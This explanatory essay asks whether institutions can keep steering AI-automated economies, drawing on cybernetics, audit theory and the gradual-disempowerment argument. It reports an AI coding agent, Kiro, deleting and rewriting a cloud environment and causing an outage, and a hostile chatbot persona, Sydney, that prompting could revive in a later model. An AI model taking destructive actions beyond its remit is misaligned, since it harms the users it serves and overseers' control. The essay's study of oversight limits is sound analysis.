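# Can human institutions keep steering increasingly automated economies and societies?

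## What it means for institutions to steer

Societies pursue shared goals through institutions. Legislatures write rules, agencies apply them, courts settle disputes over them, and central banks manage money and credit. Until recently, people did nearly all the thinking inside these institutions and most of it in the wider economy. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do a growing share of this work in both, including trading, lending, writing, advising and sorting applications. Researchers disagree about whether human institutions can keep directing such a society, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power.

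The word "government" comes from a Greek root for the steersman's art. A helmsman reads the ship's heading, turns the wheel, watches how far the ship comes round and turns the wheel again. *The Nerves of Government* (1963), by the political scientist Karl Deutsch, similarly treats a government as a system that corrects its course using information about its past performance. *An Analysis of Congressional Process* (Powell, 1985) later used Deutsch's ideas to sketch a computer model of the US Congress. Steering capacity is a group's ability to use its institutions to set attainable goals for a social system, reach them reliably and change them later. An oversight body is a legislature, agency, court or central bank whose job is to keep some system within bounds.

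### Setting goals and getting them

Warnings that people will "lose control" to AI are common, but few say what control is. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) offers a definition. People are in control if they can set plausibly attainable goals that would not come about anyway, and achieve them reliably. A goal is a state of the world, or a range of states, that somebody wants. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because the sun would rise anyway, and a lottery winner did not control the draw, because buying tickets is not a reliable way to get rich.

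Chin and colleagues treat setting and revising goals as a separate condition of control, because an institution can be very good at reaching a goal that no longer suits anyone. For example, the law may require a central bank to keep inflation near 2 percent a year. If the economy changes and a deadlocked parliament cannot revise the bank's mandate, the country has lost some control even if the bank hits 2 percent every year.

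The bank also needs a working control loop, the repeated cycle of sensing, deciding and intervening that all steering requires. Statisticians collect prices, and a committee compares the figures with the target and moves the interest rate. Lending and spending then shift, and the next price survey records the result. The loop can fail at any step. The price index may leave out what poor households buy, or be two months out of date. Committee members may disagree, or stick to a plan that new figures no longer support. Commercial banks may not pass the new rate on.

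Even a sound loop fails if the responses in it are too few or too weak. It then lacks what the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby called requisite variety. His law holds that a regulator's range of responses limits how much disturbance it can keep from affecting outcomes. Chin and colleagues distinguish the responses an institution could make, its intrinsic variety, from those it would actually make, its effective variety. A central bank's intrinsic variety is limited because it cannot push interest rates far below zero, or savers would switch to cash. Its effective variety is narrower still if it has the legal power to raise rates to 15 percent but its committee would never do so. Effective variety is what matters when a shock arrives. The frequency of responses matters as well as their strength, since a committee that meets every six weeks faces markets that move all day.

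The remaining condition is goal alignment. A central bank works through its staff and commercial lenders, and alongside a finance ministry. Their goals can differ from the bank's, but must not conflict with them where their work overlaps, as happens when a minister cuts taxes before an election while the bank is trying to cool spending. However, a law that ties the interest rate to a formula keeps the bank's committee faithful to its mandate but leaves it fewer ways to respond to a bank run. Chin and colleagues think this trade-off between alignment and variety arises wherever one body acts through others.

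They also state the idea formally. Let *f*(*g*, *s*) equal "yes" when *g* is a plausible goal and *s* is a system (the people, tools and routines an institution uses) that can reliably reach it. An institution controls goal *g* if it has at least one system *s* available for which *f*(*g*, *s*) = yes. Controlling *g* does not imply controlling any other goal *h*, even when *h* is a step toward *g*. For example, a central bank can control inflation without having any control over house prices.

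The framework is more useful for locating a failure than for explaining it. Its categories overlap. The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 counts as insufficient variety if one looks at the rubber seal that failed in the cold, and as misaligned goals if one looks at the pressure on NASA to launch often. Chin and colleagues also let whoever sets the goal define "plausible" and "reliable", so two honest observers can disagree about whether an institution has lost control.

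### Control over AI and control over outcomes

Most writers on AI risk have a narrower loss in mind. In the definitions that Chin and colleagues collect, control usually means people's power to constrain or oversee an AI system. But people mostly care about outcomes, such as a reliable food supply. They can lose control of an AI system without losing those outcomes, and vice versa, though writers tend to assume that the first loss brings the second.

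Suppose a central bank's forecasting model begins to produce nonsense and nobody can repair it. Staff set it aside, go back to an older model and keep inflation near target. Chin and colleagues describe a similar case at Amazon in December 2025, when the company's coding agent, Kiro, deleted and rewrote the environment behind a cloud service and caused an outage of more than 13 hours. Amazon temporarily lost control of an agent and its customers lost a service, but the wider business survived.

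Institutions can also lose control without any AI system gaining it. Chin and colleagues point to courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence and research journals swamped with fake submissions. A swamped court loses control of its caseload even if every tool involved does exactly what its user asked.

An organisation that depends on a system can keep full authority to shut it down and still have no acceptable way to run essential services afterwards, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out. If most lenders in a country approved loans with the same few AI models, the central bank's authority to order the models off would be of little use, because doing so would stop most lending.

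Control also comes in degrees, and the degree depends on the level one looks at. The Titanic could probably have sailed on with four flooded compartments, but the iceberg opened five. A country can miss an inflation target for a year and keep a sound currency, whereas a currency collapse puts most other economic goals out of reach. Whether humans are in control also can't be answered without specifying which humans and what they control. A delivery driver who steals the parcels in his van takes control of them from his employer. A central bank that raises rates sharply may regain control of inflation while households with variable-rate mortgages lose control of their budgets.

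### Load, lag, gain and lead

To judge how well a government is steering at a given moment, Deutsch borrowed four quantities from the engineering of systems that track a moving target. Powell quotes his definitions at length.

| Quantity | Deutsch's meaning | In a central bank | Effect on success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load | How far and how fast the target moves relative to the system | Size and speed of price shocks | More is worse |
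| Lag | Time from receiving news of the target to acting on it | Time from new price figures to a change of rate | More is worse |
| Gain | How much behaviour changes with each correction | How far the bank moves its rate in response | Helps up to a point, then may hurt |
| Lead | How far ahead of the last signal the system can accurately predict | How good the bank's forecasts are | More is better |

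Deutsch's lag begins when the news arrives. With fast systems, the wait before then can be the longer part of the delay, so it is more useful to measure the broader response lag, the time between a harmful change in a system and an effective institutional response. Deutsch also recognized other delays. He wanted to ask how long a government's policymakers need to notice a new situation and then decide, how much time wider consultation adds, and how long officials and citizens need to change their habits once they receive orders.

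Gain differs from the others because past some point more of it stops helping. *Everything Is Under Control*, in American Scientist, describes a car's speed controller that works by adding up past errors. If the car cannot hold 60 on a steep climb, the shortfall accumulates, and the controller may compensate by driving at 80 down the other side. A central bank that keeps tightening because last year's inflation was too high can overshoot in the same way.

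Lag makes this worse. Let *e* be the gap between inflation and its target. Suppose no new shocks arrive and in each period the bank subtracts *g* times the gap it last measured. With current figures, the gap becomes (1 − *g*)*e* each period and dies away for any *g* between 0 and 2. With figures one period old, the rule is *e*(*t*+1) = *e*(*t*) − *g·e*(*t*−1), and the swings grow once *g* passes 1. With figures two periods old, the limit drops to about 0.62. An institution with old information therefore has to act gently, which copes badly with a heavy load of shocks. Good forecasts are one remedy because they make up for the age of the figures.

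Real governments seldom have a single numerical target, so the arithmetic describes them only loosely. Deutsch acknowledged that goals drift and sometimes have to change completely. In his account, a political system's capacity to learn depends on how many uncommitted resources it has relative to the responses a new problem demands. An agency that has assigned all its staff to routine work may do that work perfectly and still have nobody free to handle an unexpected problem.

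### Lost compared with what?

No majority has ever been able to command outcomes at will, so talk of "losing" control can exaggerate how much control anyone had. If most citizens of a liberal democracy wanted a particular company to close a data centre, property law, courts and parliamentary procedure could delay them for years or stop them. The same was true of factories long before anyone worried about AI.

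Some social theorists deny that anyone can control a society. Chin and colleagues discuss two of them, Watson and Brezovec, who hold that outsiders can only perturb a social system and would do better to learn its logic and shape its conditions. Chin and colleagues reply that shaping conditions is itself an indirect form of control. That seems right. Central banks, for example, influence prices in a market economy by changing the terms on which other people set them.

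The historical objection is harder to answer, because political scientists have measured how far ordinary democratic control falls short. In *The Democratic Deficit in the States*, Lax and Phillips (2012) estimated public opinion in each US state on 39 policies, in areas including abortion, health care and education. Greater public support made a policy much more likely, but policy matched majority opinion only half the time. Matsusaka (2010) examined ten high-profile issues across the 50 states and found a match in 59 percent of cases, nine percentage points more than random policymaking would produce.

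Legislators' own votes do somewhat better, agreeing with majority opinion 66 percent of the time (Matsusaka 2025). The sample, as described in an earlier version of the study (Matsusaka 2024), was 4,094 votes on 32 laws in nine states where citizens can force a popular vote on a law by collecting signatures. Laws that provoke such petitions are presumably contested, so the figure may not hold for routine legislation.

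These numbers are a poor baseline for measuring a loss of control. If the majority gets its preferred policy only about half the time, that share has little room to fall. The numbers also treat a majority of 51 percent the same as one of 80 percent, although constitutions deliberately slow narrow majorities. *Democratic deficit on salient issues* (2018) examined seven health and immigration issues and found that, after accounting for past policy, states were more likely to bring their policies into line with public opinion when the majority was larger.

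A workable baseline is how often large, lasting majorities achieved goals within the country's means in the decades before widespread automation, and how many years it took them. Such a majority could be defined as two-thirds of voters through two successive elections, though these cut-offs are a convention and others would do. Steering capacity has fallen if comparable majorities now succeed less often, wait longer, or can no longer undo what an earlier majority did. A specialised body should be compared with its own record. For a central bank, this means how often it kept inflation within a point of its target, and how quickly it brought inflation back to that range after a shock of similar size.

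Even a clear decline in steering capacity would not show that AI caused it, since richer donors or a more divided parliament could produce the same figures. Who gained also matters. If a few owners of AI companies now get what large majorities used to get, most people have lost steering capacity to those owners.

### How far automation has gone

By 2026 automation had spread well into markets, advice and administration, though unevenly, and Chin and colleagues gather many of the cases. Algorithms place trades and AI models score borrowers. The payments company Klarna reported that its AI assistant did the work of 700 customer-service agents, then went back to hiring people when service on unusual cases got worse. In 2025 a US major general said he consulted ChatGPT on leadership decisions, and Albania appointed a chatbot, Diella, as a minister. In March 2026 Amazon, which had made its AI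 coding tool Kiro mandatory for most of its engineers, had a series of storefront failures. Internal documents linked them to AI-assisted changes, a link Amazon disputed. The same month, police in Essex, England, paused their use of live facial recognition after a study found racial bias. In May 2026 Starbucks Korea ran a promotion with a slogan, reportedly written by a generative AI tool, that many Koreans read as mocking the country's pro-democracy movement. Seven people had approved the campaign over four stages, some without opening the attachments, and someone reportedly added the slogan afterwards. Few companies supply the models for such tools. By late 2025 three companies sold an estimated 88 percent of the language-model access that businesses buy for their own software.

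None of this by itself shows that anyone has lost the capacity to steer. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that adoption figures don't distinguish uses of AI that strengthen people from uses that weaken them; a programmer who has AI write all her code may be getting more of what she wants. The post suggests testing overseers by sending them cases they ought to flag and counting how many they let through. A reply notes that such a test would miss overseers who see the problem but stay quiet because they fear liability, or who respond too slowly.

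### Four views

People expect institutions to fail for different reasons. Some argue from Ashby's law that automated systems will become too complex and too fast for any regulator. Others expect gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and states as AI replaces human participation, without any sudden takeover. They argue that institutions have served people largely because they depended on them, and that this dependence is ending.

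Optimists also disagree among themselves. Advocates of polycentric governance, which is rule by many partly independent authorities whose domains overlap, think this system can cope where a single central authority would be overwhelmed. A more confident group expects people to stay in charge because they will own the AI systems, write the laws that bind them and have loyal AI to act for them. Critics of the gradual disempowerment argument accept some of it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes on the argument, agrees that cultures have so far had to keep people economically productive, and that they would no longer have to once AI made human labour obsolete.

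Ashby's followers and the polycentrists disagree about how many points in a system an overseer has to reach, and about whether overseers can see and act in time. Both kinds of optimist rely on regulators who fall behind usually catching up. If they do, the mismatch in speed is temporary. The dispute over disempowerment is about whether the public can still learn what is happening and respond, and how much leverage people keep when nobody needs their labour. Anyone who hopes to close the gap with better tools has to explain how an oversight body can use AI without becoming unable to switch it off, like the lenders.

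## The view that a regulator must match what it regulates

Pessimists who start from Ashby's law argue that an agency has a limited number of responses, such as warning, fining, inspecting or suspending a licence. If the systems it oversees can go wrong in more ways than it has responses, and each way needs its own response, the agency will handle some of them wrongly, even if its staff work hard and no AI is hostile. Ashby expressed this idea mathematically in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), a book on control and communication in machines and living things.

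### Ashby's table

He set up a game between a disturbance and a regulator. The disturbance picks a row of a table, the regulator sees the row and picks a column, and the cell where the row and column meet gives the outcome. In the example below, a bank supervisor faces six kinds of trouble and can issue three orders. The letters *a* to *f* stand for outcomes.

| Trouble | Order α | Order β | Order γ |
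|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *a* | *b* | *e* |
| 2 | *b* | *a* | *f* |
| 3 | *c* | *e* | *a* |
| 4 | *d* | *f* | *c* |
| 5 | *e* | *d* | *b* |
| 6 | *f* | *c* | *d* |

Suppose the supervisor wants outcome *a* every time. Order α produces it for trouble 1, β for trouble 2 and γ for trouble 3. Each column contains *a* only once, so no order produces it for troubles 4 to 6. The best the supervisor can do for those three is to get the same other outcome, *d*, each time. With six troubles and three orders, the supervisor can't reduce the outcomes to fewer than two.

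This reasoning assumes that no response gives the same outcome for two different disturbances, so no letter repeats within a column. *Ashby Ch 11*, a set of notes on the relevant chapter, goes through the general case. Let the table have *r* rows and *c* columns. A regulator trying to hold one outcome has to change column with every new row. After *c* rows it must reuse a column, and a new outcome appears. The number of outcomes is therefore at least *r*/*c*. Logarithms to base 2 turn the counts into bits and the division into subtraction:

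*V*(outcomes) ≥ *V*(disturbances) − *V*(regulator)

Ashby summarized this view as "only variety can destroy variety". For example, if a regulator has 8 possible responses (3 bits) to 1,024 equally likely disturbances (10 bits), at least 128 outcomes (7 bits) remain. It would need 16 responses to halve that number and 1,024 to reduce it to one.

The formula gives the best result a regulator can achieve, and a regulator may do much worse. In one of Ashby's tables, which the post *Cybernetics • Requisite Variety* discusses, the regulator can force the outcome it wants whatever the disturbance. Ashby called that position "peculiarly favourable". In a less favourable table, the regulator may have no move that produces that outcome.

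An automated economy may have far more possible states than a regulator has responses. Twenty lending models, each of which can independently be sound or faulty, have 2²⁰ joint states, a little over a million. If every joint state needed its own response, a twenty-first model would double the number of responses required. Agencies' powers do not grow that fast, because they come from statutes and legislatures add new ones slowly. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, expect manual human oversight to fail in some settings because it cannot operate across enough actors and environments. The frequency of responses matters too, so Chin and colleagues count how often a democracy holds elections as part of its variety.

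### What looking can add

Ashby's regulator sees every disturbance perfectly. Real ones do not, and later work put a price on that. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, measured control by how far it lowers a system's entropy, the average number of bits it takes to specify which state the system is in. They compared acting blind, which engineers call open-loop control, with acting on an observation, which is closed-loop or feedback control. Their main theorem is

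Δ*H*(closed) ≤ Δ*H*(open) + *I*(*X*;*C*)

Here Δ*H*(closed) is the entropy, or uncertainty, that a controller removes with feedback, Δ*H*(open) is the most it could remove without it, and *I*(*X*;*C*) is the information the controller has gathered about the system's state *X*. Each bit the controller gathers therefore lets it remove at most one extra bit of uncertainty.

Their example is a system that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, with a controller that can leave it alone or flip it. If the controller flips it without looking, the result is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. A controller that looks first can flip only the 1s, so the system always ends at 0 and one bit of information has removed one bit of uncertainty.

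The 7-bit floor in the earlier example follows from the same inequality. A choice among eight responses can reflect at most 3 bits about what happened, and if no response gives two disturbances the same outcome, acting without information doesn't reduce uncertainty. The inequality also covers a failure that counting responses would miss. If a supervisor has eight legal orders but learns about each bank only from a yes-or-no filing, it gathers 1 bit. At least 9 bits of uncertainty remain, and the supervisor can do no better with eight orders than with two. New powers therefore do little for an agency that lacks the information to decide when to use them.

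Touchette and Lloyd call low entropy a prerequisite of control, but it does not guarantee success. For example, a government could hold unemployment very steadily at 20 percent.

### Keeping pace with instability

So far the regulator has acted once. Many troubles grow while it waits, and for these the data-rate theorem sets the flow of information that control needs. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?*, summarise the classical result: information must reach the controller at least as fast as the system's unstable parts expand. In a linear system, each independent pattern of deviation multiplies by a fixed factor λ per time step when nobody intervenes. The usual condition on the rate *R*, in bits per step, is

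*R* > Σ log₂|λᵢ|, summed over the patterns with |λᵢ| > 1

Suppose a regulator knows that a deviation lies within a range one unit wide. If the deviation doubles every minute, the range is two units wide a minute later. One bit of information, identifying which half of the range the deviation is in, cuts the range back to one unit. Exactly 1 bit a minute therefore only keeps the uncertainty from growing, and the regulator needs more than that to reduce it. A deviation that doubles every second requires more than 60 bits a minute, and ten independent deviations doubling every second require more than 600.

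Sixty bits is only about eight typed characters, and any large bank sends its supervisor far more than that. But only bits that reduce uncertainty about the growing deviation count towards the theorem's requirement, and a thousand-page filing may contain none. In the classical theorem, the system is measured perfectly and the measurement is then sent through a narrow channel. Li and colleagues study the case where the measurement itself is poor. They prove that the observations must carry information about the unstable part of the system at least as fast as that part expands, whatever estimator or controller is used afterwards. Their guarantee of success requires an extra margin when the remaining uncertainty has an awkward shape. For an oversight body, this means that neither better analysts nor better AI can recover information that the reporting forms never captured.

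The flow also has to continue. In a longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, Touchette and Lloyd simulated a controller on the logistic map, a one-line equation whose output jumps chaotically. They switched the controller on at step 50, and the output settled near its target. When they switched it off at step 150, the instability came back at once. They also ran about 10,000 trajectories for each of four targets, with sensors of varying precision. By their theory, the controller could not keep the output within a range smaller than about 1.2 to 1.7 times the sensor's precision, depending on how unstable the target was. The simulated results all stayed above that limit.

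The formula does not carry over neatly to economies, because they are not linear. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) explains that holding a state near a point, keeping it inside a region and stabilising it from any starting point are fundamentally different problems in nonlinear systems, whereas similar methods handle all three in linear systems. Growth rates also change, as when a bank run accelerates and then stops once the deposits are gone. *Action-Directed Information for Distributed Control and Agentic Interaction* (2026) uses the theorem only as motivation for a study of a simulated walking machine, and notes that a machine can stay perfectly predictable while following the wrong path after a fault.

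The formula weakens the pessimists' case because its sum excludes patterns that die away by themselves. A regulator may therefore need hardly any information to supervise a vast market that corrects its own errors, while it needs a great deal to supervise one small runaway process.

### Does a regulator have to understand the system?

A related slogan is that every good regulator must be a model of the system it regulates. It comes from a theorem in Conant and Ashby (1970), *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, whose abstract states it for any regulator that is "maximally both successful and simple". If true, the slogan would be a problem for agencies that oversee AI systems whose workings nobody fully understands.

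Success here means making outcomes as predictable as possible. If a regulator sometimes responds to the same state of the system in two ways that lead to different outcomes, it could make outcomes more predictable by always choosing the response that leads to the more common outcome. If both responses lead to the same outcome, the second adds needless complexity. So the best and simplest regulator has one fixed response to each state. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) restates this conclusion as the existence of a deterministic function from the system's states to the regulator's actions. Conant and Ashby call a regulator with such a function a model of the system.

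By that standard a thermostat is a model of its surroundings, and it is the standard example in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*. A printed list of instructions would also qualify. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), John Wentworth writes that the theorem's original paper may have "the most misleading title and summary" of any mathematics paper he has seen. People who build models usually reconstruct a system's variables or structure from evidence, and he argues that the claim is false in that sense of "model".

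Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, add that the original theorem covers only good regulators without unnecessary complexity. Research on artificial life has also produced many simple agents that do their tasks with no apparent model inside. Virgo and colleagues base their replacement theorem on a minimal definition, under which a regulator is good if it and its environment have some set of acceptable joint states that they never leave once they enter it. They prove that an observer can always interpret such a regulator as having beliefs about its environment that it updates as new input arrives. But these beliefs may be trivial, and they depend as much on the observer's interpretation as on the regulator.

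Chin and colleagues cite Conant and Ashby's 1970 theorem for the claim that a decision-maker must have a good model of the environment it manipulates. The theorem doesn't establish this, though it may be sound advice. A food inspector who closes any kitchen with a warm refrigerator can protect diners without knowing any microbiology. But someone needed microbiology to choose the temperature, and will need it again if a new microbe grows in the cold. Wentworth also proposes a repaired theorem, in which a regulator working through an information bottleneck may have to build a real model. Agencies often resemble that case, since inspectors compress months of observation into a short file that colleagues later use for decisions nobody anticipated.

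### Audits and agents

Janssen's *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) is the most careful recent application of these ideas to AI. AI agents choose their sequence of actions as they go, using tools and other models, and their designers cannot list the sequences in advance. A point-in-time audit happens once, while the agents keep producing new behaviour. Janssen concludes that such an audit is the wrong class of oversight for these systems if it is the only one used, and describes this as "an application, not an information-theoretic proof". That caution is right, because nobody has counted the relevant states of a fleet of agents, and an audit that led a company to restrict what its agents can do would still have an effect after it ended.

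Janssen's main argument is that ordinary logs leave out important information. Suppose a bank allows one agent to read confidential papers about a merger and another to send messages to the trading desk. The legal question is whether anything the first agent read reached the traders through the second. A log of who did what and when cannot settle that. It would also have to identify which data were confidential and trace what each message drew on. Similarly, a log may show that an action ran without showing whether anyone had the authority and time to stop it.

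This is the same problem as with the yes-or-no filing, except that the record is much larger. Janssen predicts that collecting more log entries without those labels and links will add less and less, and has designed a test in which three panels of experts answer the same questions from three kinds of record. The July 2026 report does not yet give results. Janssen also applies Conant and Ashby's theorem only to overseers who can affect what happens next, not to those who only review past events.

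### Cutting the variety that arrives

The pessimistic argument mostly concerns the regulator's variety, which is only one of the two terms on the right-hand side of the inequality. Berrisford (2019), in *Ashby's law of requisite variety*, notes that the management theorist Stafford Beer gave equal weight to amplifying the variety of the controller and attenuating the variety of what it controls. Governments have always relied heavily on attenuation.

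Licensing keeps some disturbances from occurring. A regulator that approves only a few designs of lending model never has to deal with the failures peculiar to the others. Rules prevent some kinds of conduct in the same way. A buffer instead makes many disturbances end the same way. A bank whose capital equals 10 percent of its assets stays solvent after any smaller loss, whether the cause was fraud, a faulty model or a flood, and its supervisor doesn't need to tell these apart in time. Touchette and Lloyd call such effects many-to-one transitions. They violate Ashby's assumption that no response gives the same outcome for two disturbances. If a response can merge up to *k* disturbances into one outcome, the floor falls from *r*/*c* to *r*/(*ck*). *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Principia Cybernetica, subtracts a constant *K* for buffering, which is log₂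 *k* in this example.

Coarse goals also help, because an institution usually needs only to keep an essential variable within bounds, and many outcomes do that. The table shows how each change affects the example with 1,024 disturbances and 8 responses.

| Change | Bits | Fewest outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 − 3 = 7 | 128 |
| Twice as many responses | 10 − 4 = 6 | 64 |
| Licensing that excludes 15 of every 16 disturbances | 6 − 3 = 3 | 8 |
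| A buffer that merges disturbances in groups of 16 | 10 − 3 − 4 = 3 | 8 |
| A goal that treats outcomes alike in groups of 16 | 7 − 4 = 3 | 8 groups |

If their effects add up, any two of the last three changes lower the floor to a single outcome. Reaching that point by adding responses alone would take 1,016 more. Berrisford's other options include dividing the work among several controllers. The political economist Elinor Ostrom drew this idea from Ashby in defending overlapping authorities, and the physicist Yaneer Bar-Yam refined it by counting variety separately at each scale.

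Attenuation has drawbacks. Capital held in reserve cannot be lent, and strict licensing keeps out good designs along with bad ones. Kolt and colleagues favour open-ended standards because no rulebook can foresee every contingency. These standards leave part of the work to whoever must later decide whether a firm met them. That is usually less work, since most conduct never leads to a dispute, but the decision comes after the harm.

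The reduction can also shrink over time. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that companies will design around legal categories. They may split a high-risk AI system into parts that each fall below the threshold, or put a low-risk model into a chain of decisions where it does serious harm. A licensing rule that excluded 15 of 16 kinds of trouble when it was written may exclude only 12 a few years later. Paz reasons from the general behaviour of adaptive systems, so how fast real rules weaken remains an empirical question. Even if they weaken slowly, an agency has to keep working on the categories themselves.

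### Who counts the states?

Whether a society has more variety than its government depends on which states someone chooses to count. A thermostat with a 100-degree scale can only switch the heater on or off, so Berrisford counts two relevant states, above the set temperature and below it. Someone who manages a lake for its water level has fewer states to distinguish than someone who manages it for its fish.

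The number of states a regulator faces can vary enormously with what it needs to track. Berrisford imagines classifying each citizen as rich or poor and as communist or capitalist, which gives four states per person. In a country of a million people, a ministry that tracked everyone individually would face four to the power of one million possible states, or 2 million bits. If it needed only the number of people in each category, it would face about 57 bits. If it needed to know only whether most people were poor, it would face one bit.

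Even a fair count can mislead, because disturbances are rarely equally likely. If 8 of the 1,024 account for 99 percent of cases, in equal shares, and the rest share the remaining 1 percent, the average uncertainty is about 3.2 bits instead of 10. A regulator with eight well-chosen responses will then look highly competent most of the time, but whether it is in control depends on how it handles the other 1,016. Kolt and colleagues stress that tightly connected systems are prone to rare cascades with very large effects, and that many applications built on one AI model can fail together. Shared models reduce the number of different problems, since a single repair may fix thousands of products. The difficulty is then responding strongly enough and soon enough.

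Berrisford also points out that enough variety is necessary for control but not sufficient. The controller must also be tightly connected to the variables it is meant to change, and other forces must not be pushing them elsewhere. A financial regulator with a thousand possible orders still has to reach the firms that matter. How many it must reach is a separate question, which depends on how the firms are connected.

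### Where the argument still bites

The law holds whenever its assumptions do, but it limits a regulator in practice mainly where buffers and coarse goals are unavailable. They are usually available for aggregate goals such as solvency or a low death rate, so an agency can meet those goals while knowing very little about most of what happens.

Individual rights are a harder case. When a law entitles every applicant for a loan or benefit to a lawful decision, a good average does not help the person wrongly refused. Verdicts cannot be pooled the way an insurer pools financial losses. If AI systems multiply the decisions and the ways they can be wrong, courts and appeal bodies will need more capacity to tell cases apart, or the legislature will have to accept that the right will often go unenforced. The pessimists' arithmetic roughly fits this situation, although the capacity needed depends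 on the number of disputable cases rather than the complexity of society as a whole.

Fast, self-reinforcing processes are the other hard case. Unless a limit set in advance stops their growth, someone or something has to keep receiving relevant information about them as fast as they grow. An annual inspection can check that such a limit exists, but cannot replace it. Kolt and colleagues accept that automated oversight may become necessary for such processes, despite its own risks.

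Ashby's law applies regardless of who chooses the goals. An agency could automate itself to gain all the variety it needs, and then reach its targets with very little help from the public it is supposed to serve.

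## The view that institutions will stop depending on people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary competition is reducing how much economies, cultures and states need people. In this account, people lose influence because firms, publishers and ministries find that they can manage without them, even if each AI system does exactly what its operator asks.

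The argument consists of six claims. Kulveit and colleagues call an economy or a government "aligned" when it broadly gives people what they want.

1. Large systems such as economies and governments are fairly well aligned today, but they do not stay aligned automatically.
2. People keep them aligned explicitly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems need human labour and thought.
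3. As the systems come to need less labour and thought from people, both kinds of influence weaken, and results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so misalignment in one can make the others worse.
6. If many systems drift together, people could become unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and eventually unable to secure basic necessities.

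### Two kinds of influence

People use explicit influence deliberately, as when voters remove a government or shoppers boycott a brand. They have implicit influence without planning to, because institutions depend on them. Even a government that ignores its voters needs nurses to turn up, firms to pay tax and police to obey orders, so it has a reason to keep those people healthy, solvent and reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues think implicit influence may matter more, and that people underrate it because no society has ever been without it.

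Proponents of this view accept that governments have seized property and organised genocide even while they depended on human labour. But that dependence left some people with influence over those governments and helped bring down regimes that could not meet basic needs. A largely automated state might not have that limit.

A forum post, *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, objects that the framework assumes institutions are already aligned well enough for corrective feedback to work, so a mistake about today's alignment would affect every later step. Lax and Phillips found that policy in US states matched majority opinion only half the time, which gives the objection some support. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile of the problem by a careers-advice organisation, judges alignment by a looser standard, noting that humanity has become more numerous, richer and longer-lived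 despite wars and pollution. A government can ignore majority opinion half the time and still keep its workforce fed and educated, so the opinion figures are stronger evidence against explicit influence than against implicit influence.

### The economy

According to figures that Kulveit and colleagues cite, consumer spending is about 70 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) in the United States, and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60 percent for over a century. The two are connected because people spend what they earn from work. Customers buy coffee with money they earn in other jobs, and their spending pays the farmers, drivers and baristas who supply it. If AI systems do the work instead, people will no longer have wages to spend. Unless owners or governments pass some income on to them, production will shift towards whoever has money.

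People's explicit tools for influencing institutions also weaken. A strike has little effect on an employer whose machines can do the work, and a boycott matters less when the boycotters account for a small share of sales. A harmful industry that few people would agree to work in could use AI instead.

Earlier machines mostly took over narrow tasks and left people to move into more complex ones. A calculator did the arithmetic, but a person still had to decide what to calculate. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to do both kinds of work, and list several reasons for firms to let it. A firm can copy a trained AI system for the price of computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers must pay social contributions and at least the minimum wage for human workers, but face few such costs for AI. Firms and students may also stop investing in skills that they expect machines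 to have soon, which makes the machines more necessary.

People may get no early warning from wages. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages first rise as automation spreads, then collapse before machines can do every task.

The drift could begin while everyone still has a job. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, expect people to compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AI. For example, newspapers staffed by such teams might produce more articles at lower cost, but the articles might reflect values that their writers would not have expressed alone. If those papers drove out the others, journalism would have moved away from human values even if the number of journalists had not fallen.

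### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a population of ideas and practices that compete to spread. Until now, all of them have needed people to spread them. Recipes and money spread partly because they helped the communities that adopted them. A destructive creed could also spread, but a community it ruined tended to lose out to others, and the creed died out too. AI systems can already write and recommend material, and they may come to make up much of its audience. Ideas could then spread widely without helping any community of people, or even while harming one.

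Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers covered it, and the text entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in Meta's Llama 3.1 model. They accept that the harm was small. The case also shows less independence from people than the theory predicts, because human fascination made Sydney famous.

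Speed is a separate concern, because people were slow to learn to recognise spam and crude propaganda. If AI systems can test thousands of variants of a message and keep the most persuasive, new kinds of manipulation may reach the public before people have learned to resist the previous ones, even if all the material is still aimed at human tastes.

### The state

Governments have needed their citizens for money, administration and force. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this need pushed states to become more inclusive. A state that wants productive taxpayers and motivated soldiers has reason to provide schools and extend political rights. That reason would weaken if most revenue came from AI companies. The nearest precedent they give is the rentier state, which gets most of its income from sources such as oil. The evidence on how such states treat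 their citizens is mixed.

Governments' need for people to enforce their rule may matter more than their need for people to tax. Soldiers and police can refuse orders or stand aside during an uprising, and they have families among the people they police, so even a dictator has to avoid angering too many of them. Automated surveillance and weapons would reduce the number of people whose refusal matters, and might let a government break up a protest before it grew. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, thinks the link between taxation and representation is less important than people's power to withhold their work or rebel.

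If AI systems drafted and applied the law, the courts and the civil service would lose the discretion of human officials, who interpret rules as they apply them and can bend a rule that would produce an absurd result. The law might also become too intricate for anyone to use without another AI system.

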